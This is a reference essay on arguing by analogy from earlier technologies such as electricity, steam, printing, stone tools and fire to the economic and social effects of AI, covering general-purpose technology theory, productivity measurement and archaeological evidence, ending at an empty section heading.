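# Using earlier tools and general-purpose technologies to judge the impact of AI

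## Arguments from past technologies to AI, and the terms they use

People often try to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economies and societies by looking at what followed an older technology, such as the printing press, the steam engine or electric power. Philosophers call this reasoning by analogy. Economists, historians, central bankers and company heads all apply it to AI, partly because most of the effects in dispute have not happened yet and there is little other evidence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people tend to use them on subjects they do not yet understand well.

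Jakob Nielsen's 2026 essay *How Big Is AI?* ranks AI as the fourth revolution on the scale of stone axes, farming and the Industrial Revolution, far above the internet. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, compares AI to fire and electricity. He called it more profound than either at a town hall event in 2018, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai*, and again at Davos in January 2020, in an interview reported in Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). In April 2023, Prakash (2023) noted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* that Pichai had been saying this for years. The computer scientist Andrew Ng titled a January 2017 talk "Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity". Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, cite Ng along with Wheeler (2024)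 and Smith (2025), who chose the printing press, and Simos and colleagues (2022), who chose steam power. The economist Tim Harford, in *The Singer sewing machine and lessons in disruption*, uses the sewing machine to argue that the effects of labour-saving inventions are hard to predict.

Pichai's remark conveys little besides the size of AI's impact. Qadri and colleagues, who work at Google Research, call such comparisons "gestalt analogies" and object that they don't specify which property of the old technology AI is supposed to share. Somebody who likens AI to the printing press may mean that it spreads text on a larger scale, that it unsettles the people who used to decide what counts as knowledge, or that it speeds up cultural change. Each reading implies a different lesson and a different policy.

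The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects in *Against historic normalization* that people who turn to history in uncertain times mostly come back with a story that ends well, and that leaving the ending unspoken makes the story more consoling. Rikki Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, states the happy ending in the rest of the title, "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". A comforting conclusion may still be correct, but finding out requires examining each part of the argument.

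### The parts of an analogical argument

Bartha also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. The source case, S, is the past technology we know about, and the target case, T, is the new one we want to know about. S resembles T in certain known respects and has some further feature, Q, so T has Q too, or something like it. The premises give this conclusion some support but never make it certain, and how much support they give depends on what connects the known resemblances to Q.

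Even a perfect resemblance can lack the right kind of connection. The entry takes an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments: everything bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

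Counting resemblances also fails because some resemblances weaken the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might lead one to suspect simple life on Mars. Mars today is so cold that it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, so the warmer early Mars was probably more hospitable, and the argument for life there is stronger even though it resembled Antarctica less.

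Bartha sets two conditions for a good analogical argument. In the source case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to prevent it. With technologies, the connection is normally causal, so the argument must explain why the electric motor, for example, had the effect it had.

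Mary Hesse, an earlier philosopher of science, required a causal link between the known similarities and the predicted one. Bartha thinks this is too strict. He cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning as well. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but he had a strong correlation and could end his note by calling for an experiment. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity has only a handful of source cases and no experiment to run, so the argument depends almost entirely on the causal link.

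Mary Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, a speech she gave as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, supplies one. Her argument has all the parts:

| Part | In Daly's argument |
|---|---|
| Source case | Electric power in American industry |
| Target case | AI in firms today |
| Shared features | Decades between basic research and commercial use; early users fit the new technology into old ways of working |
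| Further feature of the source case | Strong productivity growth arrived only in the 1920s, nearly 100 years after Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry generated electric current |
| Causal link | A new motor in an unchanged factory saves some money; the large gains need a factory designed around it |
| Conclusion | AI will probably transform productivity only once firms redesign their work |

Several lenders now use AI to check documents and review bank loan applications, which saves time and money but leaves the overall process unchanged. Daly compares this to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor without changing the factory floor.

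Setting out the argument this way also makes it easier to see where an opponent could challenge it. Nielsen grants that firms must redesign their work, but holds that AI can teach workers to use it, rewrite the procedures it is used in and document its own deployment, which no electric motor could do. He concludes that the usual delay may shrink. This difference between AI and motors bears directly on the causal link, so evidence about firms could settle the matter. AI is also made of software and motors of copper, but that difference alone does not show whether the delay will shrink.

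### Four questions

People put four questions to history about AI, and a source case that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Some arguments use past technologies to estimate **how soon** AI will matter. Daly's speech, for example, puts the wait at nearly a century, but she counts from the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers laid AI's foundations. By her count, much of the wait may already be over.

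Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, writes in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, that earlier technologies as widely applicable as AI raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. If growth would otherwise be 1.5 percent a year, one extra point for ten years makes output per hour about 10 percent higher than without the boost, and 1.5 extra points for twenty years makes it about 34 percent higher. Some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 points a year. Syverson notes that nobody has observed such a rate across a whole economy, and that growth that fast might not give displaced workers time to find other jobs.

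When an optimist or a pessimist predicts the effects of AI, a reader has to ask whom they have in mind. Niall Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes how mechanised weaving ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers in the middle of the nineteenth century, leaving many to survive on collapsing wages and 18-hour days. By then, output per worker in Britain had been rising for decades while real wages stood still. Kristian Niemietz, in *On the future of think tanks in an age of AI*, covers two centuries of technological change, including power looms, and stresses that Britain's employment rate nonetheless reached a record high in 2019. Both are right, because Kishtainy follows particular people through their working lives, while Niemietz counts jobs across the country and over generations.

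The atomic bomb is the favourite comparison for the question of **who will control AI**. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses how Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because their rivals could sabotage it. The review also notes that governments took charge of nuclear technology early, whereas private companies lead in AI, and that AI is software, whereas a bomb needs physical material. These differences are critical to the question of control because deterrence and inspection both depend on who holds the technology and whether others can see it. Another weakness of the analogy, which the review credits to Zaidi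 and Dafoe (2021), is that there is only one nuclear age to learn from.

### Tools, models, agents and general-purpose technologies

A **tool** is an artefact whose user sets the goal and directs its operation. An axe is a tool, and so is a spreadsheet.

A **general-purpose technology** is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the sectors that use it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples. Economists shorten the term to "GPT", which can be confused with the AI models of the same name, where it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Whether AI meets the criteria depends on how far it has spread and what it has led to. The definition doesn't cover who directs the technology, so calling AI a general-purpose technology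 leaves open whether it is a tool.

An **AI model** is a trained program that turns an input into an output. A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Most people use models through products. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between the language model, the code editor that a company builds on it, and the people who adopt that editor to make simple apps. A model can improve suddenly, while products and their users' habits take much longer to change.

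An **AI agent** is an AI system that receives a goal and chooses and carries out the steps itself, often with access to other software. The same model can be used as a tool or as an agent. A programmer who accepts or rejects each line that a language model suggests is using it as a tool. If she gives the model a bug report, access to the code and permission to run tests, and leaves it to fix the bug, she is using it as an agent. Nielsen writes that every earlier tool required its user to understand how to do the job, whereas AI requires only a statement of what the user wants. But some earlier tools also required only that, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees may know nothing about boilers. Unlike a thermostat, which has one goal and a fixed routine for reaching it, an AI agent works out a routine for goals that its makers never listed.

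**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology from its first users through an economy. The slides draw on a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which separates diffusion from the steps before it: invention (a new AI method), innovation (a product that uses it) and adoption (one person's or firm's decision to take it up). Adoption figures alone can mislead. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but most of them used it so rarely that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Use has grown since then. The same gap between how many people have a technology and how much they use it recurs throughout the history of older technologies.

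### How economists measure productivity

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to make it. The simplest version, **labour productivity**, is output per hour of work. Ten bakers who make 1,000 loaves in an eight-hour day produce 12.5 loaves per hour of work. If the owner buys a better oven and the same bakers make 1,200 loaves in the same day, they produce 15 per hour of work. Labour productivity has risen by 20 percent, though the bakers may be working just as they did before.

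Economists therefore also calculate **total factor productivity**, the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If the new oven accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points, the other 5 are total factor productivity, perhaps from a better recipe or bakery layout. RAND, an American research institute, splits growth in labour productivity into improvements in the quality of labour, more capital for each worker, and total factor productivity, which is the remainder. This remainder includes measurement errors as well as real improvements.

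Conclusions about AI's effect today depend partly on which measure of productivity is used. Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group reports that American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since the middle of 2022. If that difference lasted a decade, it would make income per head 7 percent higher. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the rise, since it began when investment in AI was still small, and he adds that total factor productivity shows the same pattern. By contrast, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reports that the bank's own index of total factor productivity has grown only modestly over a period of solid gains in labour productivity. If the bank's index is right, much of the recent improvement looks more like the result of more capital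 per worker than of better production methods.

### The use claim

All four questions rest on the assumption that a technology has effects that can be found in the historical record. The **use claim**, the second subject of this reference after the comparisons themselves, is the different view that a technology's effects depend mainly on how people use it. It opposes **technological determinism**, the view that technologies shape society largely regardless of what people choose.

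Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the use claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their thesis. They write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to shape the outcome. They do not say that anyone intends the outcome. Cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw, and they expect the same of AI, because such effects arise from the interaction between a technology and very many people. The use claim has several versions, and one can accept that deployment matters most while denying that any one user's choices do.

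It may also hold for some effects of a technology and fail for others. Qadri and colleagues distinguish between consequences that follow from the mechanism and consequences that stay open to choice. Printing made thousands of identical copies possible and ended the errors scribes made when copying by hand, without any printer having to decide on this. The split in the Catholic Church, by contrast, depended on people who translated scripture into everyday languages and on princes who protected the reformers.

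*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that writing, printing and the calculator all provoked alarm about the human mind but mostly extended it, which is a reason to be cautious about the present alarm. But the paper adds that those technologies left the reasoning to people, while AI agents are the first to offer a substitute for the reasoning step itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should remain in control of. Under the definition above, a tool's user directs its operation, so calling AI a tool already assumes much of what the use claim needs. Anyone who uses the word for a system that picks its own steps has to show that the system fits the definition.

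## Choosing the comparison: whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Economists who compare AI with steam or electricity usually justify the comparison by classing all three as general-purpose technologies. They argue that AI belongs to this class and will therefore have the effects common to it, such as faster productivity growth. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI belongs to the class, but it is harder to defend the inference that AI will therefore have those effects.

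### The definition and the list

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into economics with a 1995 article that called such technologies "engines of growth". They also supplied the three usual criteria: wide use, continual improvement and further inventions. The third depends on incentives. A better electric motor, for example, makes it worth designing machines that nobody would have built around a worse one.

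Their model has a maker of the core technology on one side and many industries that invent uses for it on the other. Each side's inventions raise the return on the other's. But each side keeps only part of what its own inventions are worth, so both invest too little. Suppose a better chip would cost $60 million to develop and be worth $100 million, half to the designer and half to the firms that buy it. The designer would spend $60 million to earn $50 million, so it doesn't develop the chip. A firm with an idea for a new use of chips has the same problem if the idea would cost $60 million to develop and half of its $100 million value would go to the chip designer through extra sales. Each would have earned more from its project if the other had gone ahead. AI developers are in the chip designer's position, and the banks, hospitals and software firms that build on their models are in the position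 of the firms that use chips.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar took the idea back to the first farmers in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, which lists 24 general-purpose technologies:

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before the Middle Ages | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to the sixteenth century | Waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
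| Eighteenth and nineteenth centuries | Factory system, steam engine, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| Twentieth century onwards | Motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology |

Fourteen of the 24 technologies arrived after about 1750, an average of one every 18 years up to the book's publication. Other economists count only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with less agreement, computing. That is an average of one every 85 years or more. Two people who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology may therefore disagree about whether such technologies appear every generation or at most once in a lifetime.

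*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later article by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, who also wrote the book, lists six characteristics that a technology needs to qualify. The technology develops together with others that support it, as computers help engineers design the chips for new computers. It makes inventions outside that group possible, as electricity did for the computer. Some of those inventions change the structure of the economy, and often politics and society as well. No close substitute exists for most of its uses. It has many uses, or one use that most of the economy needs, as with railways. Finally, it starts out crude and improves. Hydrogen fuel cells have much of the potential but do not qualify because nobody has yet made them efficient enough to spread.

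Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave productivity growth out of their definition, so that whether these technologies raise productivity remains an open question. They give the laser as an example of a technology that has all six characteristics, with uses from astronomy to shop tills and hospitals, but never disrupted the wider economy because it fitted into existing ways of working. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, by contrast, require a long-lasting effect on the economy as a whole, and Kishtainy also includes higher productivity in his definition. Such definitions are of little use to forecasters, who could not know that AI qualified until the effect they wanted to predict had arrived.

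### Tests with patents, job postings and tasks

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) tested electricity, which almost everyone considers a clear case of a general-purpose technology. They used patent citations, reasoning that if an invention has wide effects, later patents from many industries should cite it. Their measure of generality rises as the citations spread over more industries. Researchers usually calculate such a measure by squaring each industry's share of the citations, adding up the squares and subtracting the total from one. A patent cited only by the chemical industry scores 0, and one cited equally by four industries scores 0.75.

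Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Electricity patents were unusually original, meaning they seldom cited earlier patents, but they scored lower for generality than patents in other fields, received fewer citations each and went out of date sooner.

Bekar and colleagues think this result has more to do with patents than with electricity. Citations follow legal claims, and an inventor who patents a radio or a vacuum cleaner has no reason to cite the discovery of electric power. When factory owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the shop floor, they never patented much of what they worked out. The study also left out computers and communications for lack of data. Its generality data cover 1976 to 2002, when it would have been hard to find an industry in a rich country that did without electricity.

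The reply is convincing on electricity, but it also weakens patents as evidence about AI, because a low score for AI patents would mean little if electricity also gets one. Bekar and colleagues accept patents only as a minimum estimate of what a technology has made possible. They add that a failed search for evidence cannot prove that a technology is not general-purpose. A claim that no evidence can count against is a poor basis for a forecast, so anyone who uses it should say in advance what would count as AI falling short.

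Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis (2023) compared several emerging technologies using online job postings, which show what employers want while a technology is still young. They found that machine learning, together with related data-science skills, was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. But postings can miss a technology in wide use, such as electricity, because few employers list it as a skill. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, found that about 4 percent of American postings mentioned AI skills. The share had risen from 2 percent or less around 2017, well before generative AI came into practical use, and rose only modestly after that. Employers may be holding back, or they may not need to ask for a skill that staff can pick up by typing questions to a chatbot.

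Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) looked at jobs task by task to find which ones a language model could help with. Baily and colleagues cite this study among several analyses of job descriptions that find possible uses for AI in many kinds of work. These analyses measure what firms could do with AI. Fuel cells also had potential, so a high exposure score cannot show that a technology will spread.

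Baily and colleagues use many indicators to judge whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, and productivity grew faster while it spread, but the extra growth ended once everyone had one. If such an invention raises output per hour by 5 percent and takes ten years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for that decade and nothing afterwards. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electric current, led to further inventions, each with its own period of growth. Three follow-on inventions of the same size, spaced ten years apart, would make the extra half point of annual growth last forty years. The microscope represents inventions that make research more productive.

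Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. In their 2025 paper they call this an encouraging sign for the level of productivity, but warn that firms have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. They are more confident in the 2026 version, *Generative AI*, where they write that one can expect a sustained positive effect on productivity. Both papers come from the same four economists, so the second is not an independent confirmation. The 2026 paper also bases the expected effect on AI's status as a general-purpose technology, an inference that Bekar and colleagues refuse to make.

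### Field's objection

Alexander Field, an economic historian, objected in 2008 that the category of general-purpose technologies is loose and that economists pick its members after the fact, a criticism he developed in a 2011 book. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had a single purpose but arguably very large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly mattered. Field doubted that steam, electricity and computing had histories similar enough to yield lessons for other technologies. He also accused the theorists of getting the history wrong, for example by crediting the dynamo with making commercial electric power possible when, on his account, the critical invention was the steam turbine.

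Bekar and colleagues rule out the pen because pencils and other pens can replace it. They partly concede the point about the dynamo, and now say that the general-purpose technology is the whole evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute electricity, rather than any one machine. They also admit that technologies lie on a continuum and that some will always fall just short of qualifying. But they point out that economists still find it useful to distinguish monopolies from competitive industries, though no exact number of firms separates the two.

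This is a good defence of the category as a building block for theories of growth, but a forecaster needs more from the category. The cotton gin shows that a technology outside it can have large effects, and the laser shows that one inside it can leave the wider economy unchanged. General-purpose technologies also differ from one another. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares electricity with information technology in the American economy. It finds that electricity spread more widely, while information technology seemed more revolutionary and came with a deeper slowdown in productivity.

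Even electricity may not have had the effect that people expect of general-purpose technologies. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* uses new data on electric power in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, and reports no general productivity boost like the one many models predict. Daly's argument from electricity, by contrast, is based on American industry alone. The models also give little support for a fixed pattern. According to Bekar and colleagues, only the early models made a slowdown or a surge inevitable, and they did so by unrealistically assuming that everybody recognises a general-purpose technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its whole life, and that only one is in use at a time.

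Field's complaint about hindsight is the most serious for AI. A list that leaves out failed technologies will make any new candidate look promising. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, acknowledge that economic models offer little help in predicting when the next general-purpose technology will appear, and are useful only after someone has identified it. Bekar and colleagues answer that observers saw the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early, although the computer and the internet came as a surprise. But nanotechnology is a doubtful example of foresight, because it was on the list in 2005 and the same authors still called it an emerging technology more than a decade later.

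### Farming, writing and bureaucracy as rival comparisons

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from much rarer changes on the scale of farming or industrialisation. People often confuse the two. Nielsen, for instance, ranks AI with the Industrial Revolution, a claim that needs far more evidence than the claim that AI belongs on a list of general-purpose technologies with lean production. Of the 24 technologies on the list, the domestication of plants and of animals made up the change to farming, and one might credit the steam engine and the factory system with industrialisation. The other 20 brought no change on that scale. Somebody who knew only that AI was on the list would therefore put its chance of bringing such a change at about one in six. Even this is generous, since neither steam nor the factory system industrialised Britain by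 itself.

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, do claim a change of that order. They reject the steam engine as a comparison because it replaced muscle, and propose written language, which let people store what they knew and build on it. AI goes further in their view, since it can also analyse and produce knowledge. They put this into an equation in which mental output depends on human ability, accessible knowledge and effort:

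P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

Here C is ability, K is knowledge, E is effort and A stands for everything else. Writing and printing increase K, while AI multiplies both C and E. If the three exponents are each 1/3 and AI doubles both ability and effort, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59 percent. Doubling knowledge alone would raise it by 26 percent. AI has the larger effect in this example only because Fang and colleagues assume that it acts on two inputs and writing on one, so their model expresses their opinion in symbols without testing it. They define a revolution as an increase in the marginal product of ability and effort beyond a threshold, but they set no value for the threshold.

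Writing is also on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies, so comparing AI to writing instead of steam still means comparing it to a general-purpose technology, but a forecaster can learn different things from it. Writing is closer than steam to a language model in what it works on. However, there are no productivity statistics from Mesopotamia, and the evidence on how fast writing raised output is very thin, while the records for steam are much better.

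In May 2026 Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, proposed comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies. Both handle more information than any person could. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses people's circumstances into forms and categories. A language model likewise condenses an enormous amount of text into something people can consult. The comparison draws attention to what is lost in the condensing and to who chooses the categories, which bears on who gains from AI and who controls it. It gives no figure for growth. It is also compatible with classing AI as a general-purpose technology, since the list of those technologies includes the factory system, mass production and lean production, which are all ways of organising people.

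*AI and the Economy* calls AI capital, synthetic labour, infrastructure and a general-purpose technology all at once. These labels are compatible, but they lead to different predictions, so someone who argues from all of them together can find support for almost any forecast. For example, more capital normally raises the wages of the people who work with it, while more labour similar to theirs competes with them.

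### How AI scores

AI partly meets the criterion of wide use. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau's survey found about 9 percent of firms using AI, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 72 percent a year earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the surveys. McKinsey's respondents come mostly from large corporations, and it asks about AI in any business function. The Census Bureau surveys mostly small firms and asks only about using AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census figure was only 14.9 percent. Adoption has risen since then, but the contrast suggests that firms used AI in marketing and other supporting work before they used it to produce what they sell. Some occupations were far ahead, with 92 percent of American programmers in one survey using AI tools by June 2023.

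Generative AI meets the test of continual improvement. It began with crude, rule-based chatbots in the 1960s and has improved quickly since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Baily and colleagues look for better results at the same cost, since productivity has not necessarily risen if a model does better only because its developer spent ten times as much on training it. They find such gains in designs that handle long texts with less computation, in small models that do well for their size, and in cheaper hardware. AI also helps to improve the technologies that support it, for instance by managing traffic in the data centre networks it runs on.

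AI partly meets the criterion of prompting **further inventions in the sectors that use it**. There are many new products, such as coding assistants, software that lets robots use AI models, and agents that can book a flight and adjust when the price changes. Some designers now set up a system that generates many valid designs instead of drawing each one themselves. The evidence that firms have reorganised is much weaker. The main source that Baily and colleagues cite for new forms of organisation dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Their example from finance is older still. JP Morgan credited its contract-review software in 2017 with saving 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers. Bresnahan observed in 2024 that earlier machine learning had spread mainly where firms needed little further invention to use it, above all at companies that had been digital from the start. Baily and colleagues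 also quote a McKinsey finding that over 80 percent of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. These results are consistent with a general-purpose technology at an early stage, like the dynamo, but also with a more limited invention, like the light bulb.

**It is doubtful that AI meets the criterion of having no close substitutes.** Bekar and colleagues test electricity by imagining that it disappeared. Messengers could stand in for telephones, but nothing could replace the computer or the electron microscope. If generative AI disappeared, lawyers would go back to reading contracts and programmers to writing their own code, more slowly and at greater cost. People would have to do most of the work because older rule-based programs could write up a baseball game or a company's quarterly results but not answer an open-ended request. AI will meet the criterion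 when many products need it to function, as agents and some robots already do.

**No one has yet shown that AI has transformed the economy and society.** The three-masted ship moved Europe's centre of trade from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic. Electricity made the assembly line possible, which led to the family car and then the suburb. Each of these changes took decades or longer to appear. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but they do not say when it became one.

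## What stone tools, fire and farming can show

The list of 24 general-purpose technologies begins with the first farmers, but Nielsen's stone axes and Pichai's fire are far older. Nobody left a written account of them, so archaeologists work from stones, burnt soil and bones. From these they can often tell what people made and roughly when, but they can seldom show what difference it made, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

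### Stone tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site near Lake Turkana in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, describe 149 worked stones from the first two seasons. The team dug only 19 of them out of undisturbed sediment, and the rest lay on the surface or in loose material on the slope. Stone flakes can't be dated directly, so the team dated the layers around them. Using minerals that decay at a known rate, they dated a layer of volcanic ash about ten metres below the tools to 3.31 million years ago. They then used reversals of the Earth's magnetic field and the rate at which sediment built up to date the tools to 3.3 million years ago. That is half a million years before the earliest *Homo* fossils known in 2015, and nobody knows which species made the tools.

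Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá, in *3.3-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools and Butchery Traces?*, replied that the published evidence was not yet compelling. *The First Million Years of Technology* (2025), a review by Thomas Plummer and colleagues, treats that objection as answered and adds that digs between 2014 and 2024 produced more than 250 further artefacts. But Harmand co-directed the original fieldwork and co-wrote the review, and Lomekwi 3 is still the only excavated site of its kind.

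Archaeologists sort the early tools into three industries:

| Industry | Earliest date | What its makers produced |
|---|---|---|
| Lomekwian | 3.3 million years ago | Flakes struck from heavy blocks, which weighed 3.1 kg on average, often against a stone anvil |
| Oldowan | Possibly 2.9 million, definitely 2.6 million years ago | Smaller flakes, usually struck from a stone held in one hand with a hammerstone held in the other |
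| Acheulean | About 1.7 to 1.8 million years ago | Hand axes and other large cutting tools, usually worked on two faces |

The evidence of use is best for Oldowan stone tools. At Nyayanga in Kenya, toolmakers butchered two animals of the hippopotamus family about 2.9 million years ago and left cut marks on the bones.

Toolmaking then changed very slowly. Many researchers think that Oldowan toolmakers were about equally skilled from 2.6 to 1.7 million years ago. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tools in three layers spanning 300,000 years at Namorotukunan, also in Kenya. Hawks points out in *What explains the long stasis of Oldowan sites?* that the surroundings changed over that time from a well-watered, wooded floodplain to drier country with more natural fires, while the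 tools stayed much the same. The key features of the hand axe were stable for even longer, roughly 1.5 million years, or 60,000 generations of 25 years each, according to *The acheulean handaxe*. Most archaeologists explain this stability by copying and teaching, though a few suspect that something other than culture also contributed.

The stone record may exaggerate the stagnation, because wood and bone rarely survive. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) lists bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, and wooden spears and digging sticks by 400,000 years ago, all within the age of the hand axe.

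It may also hide losses. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for a time when people forgot how to make stone tools. The four longest gaps between the 91 reliably dated Oldowan sites in Africa last 90,000 to 180,000 years. They compared each gap with the spacing of the five or ten sites next to it. No gap was unusually long by this standard, so they infer that toolmaking was continuous from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. However, 180,000 years is over 7,000 generations, long enough for a local tradition to die out and start again many times. Key and colleagues accept that repeated loss and reinvention could have left the same record.

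For AI, this evidence supports the modest conclusion that a technology does not have to keep improving just because people depend on it. But Stone Age toolmakers had no firms, research budgets or writing, so their pace is no guide to how fast AI will improve. The dates are also too uncertain to show that the intervals between great inventions are shrinking. Until 2015 the oldest known stone tools were 2.6 million years old. Finds at one site then moved that date back by 700,000 years, and a statistical estimate in Key's review puts the start of stone toolmaking at 3.9 million years ago.

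### Fire

People probably used fire long before they could make it, by taking it from natural blazes and keeping it burning. The earliest candidate sites, at Koobi Fora and Chesowanja in Kenya, are about 1.5 million years old. The evidence at Chesowanja is a few lumps of baked clay among stone tools, and *The discovery of fire by humans* notes that a natural fire next to the site could have baked the clay.

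Making fire is harder still to detect. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports what may be the oldest case, from a disused clay pit at Barnham in Suffolk, England. The team found a patch of reddened soil about 55 by 30 centimetres, over 400,000 years old, with four heat-shattered hand axes among the stones around it. Infrared analysis showed that parts of the soil had reached more than 750°C. When the team heated unburnt soil in the laboratory, its magnetic properties most closely matched those of the patch after 12 or more four-hour fires. Chemical traces in the patch also differed from those left by wildfires elsewhere in the sediment. This is good evidence that somebody kept a fire there repeatedly.

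The case for fire-making depends on two small fragments of pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. Both came from other parts of the pit, and one may have moved from its original position. Davis and colleagues argue that people must have carried the pyrite in, because it is so rare locally. Geologists had examined over 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region without finding any. If one stone in 40,000 were pyrite, a random sample of that size would contain none only about 5 percent of the time. In *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025), Nick Ashton, the study's senior author, says he had never found pyrite in over 36 years of work in the area.

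Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, observes that none of the Barnham flints bears marks from striking pyrite. French sites from about 50,000 years ago, previously the oldest direct evidence of fire-making, have the opposite problem, with hand axes whose wear looks like striking but almost no pyrite. *Use it or lose it* also criticises the study of those axes because the person who made the comparison marks knew what the researchers were looking for. The archaeologist Dennis Sandgathe accepts the Barnham finds, but told Meghan Bartels of *Scientific American* that people probably discovered and forgot fire-making many times, since dozens of other sites from this part of the Stone Age have yielded no pyrite.

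That absence is weak evidence, though. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* explains that pyrite crumbles in humid air, so most discarded pieces have probably disintegrated. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025), the archaeologist Andreu Ollé says he thinks it is easier to make fire by rubbing plant materials together, a method that would leave even less behind. He still finds the Barnham evidence solid, and discloses that he has published with Ashton.

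If Davis and colleagues are right, their find moves the oldest direct evidence of fire-making back by about 350,000 years. It does not show when fire-making was invented or how many groups had the skill, so nobody can use Pichai's comparison of AI to fire to estimate an adoption lag or a rate of diffusion.

### Changes in the users' bodies

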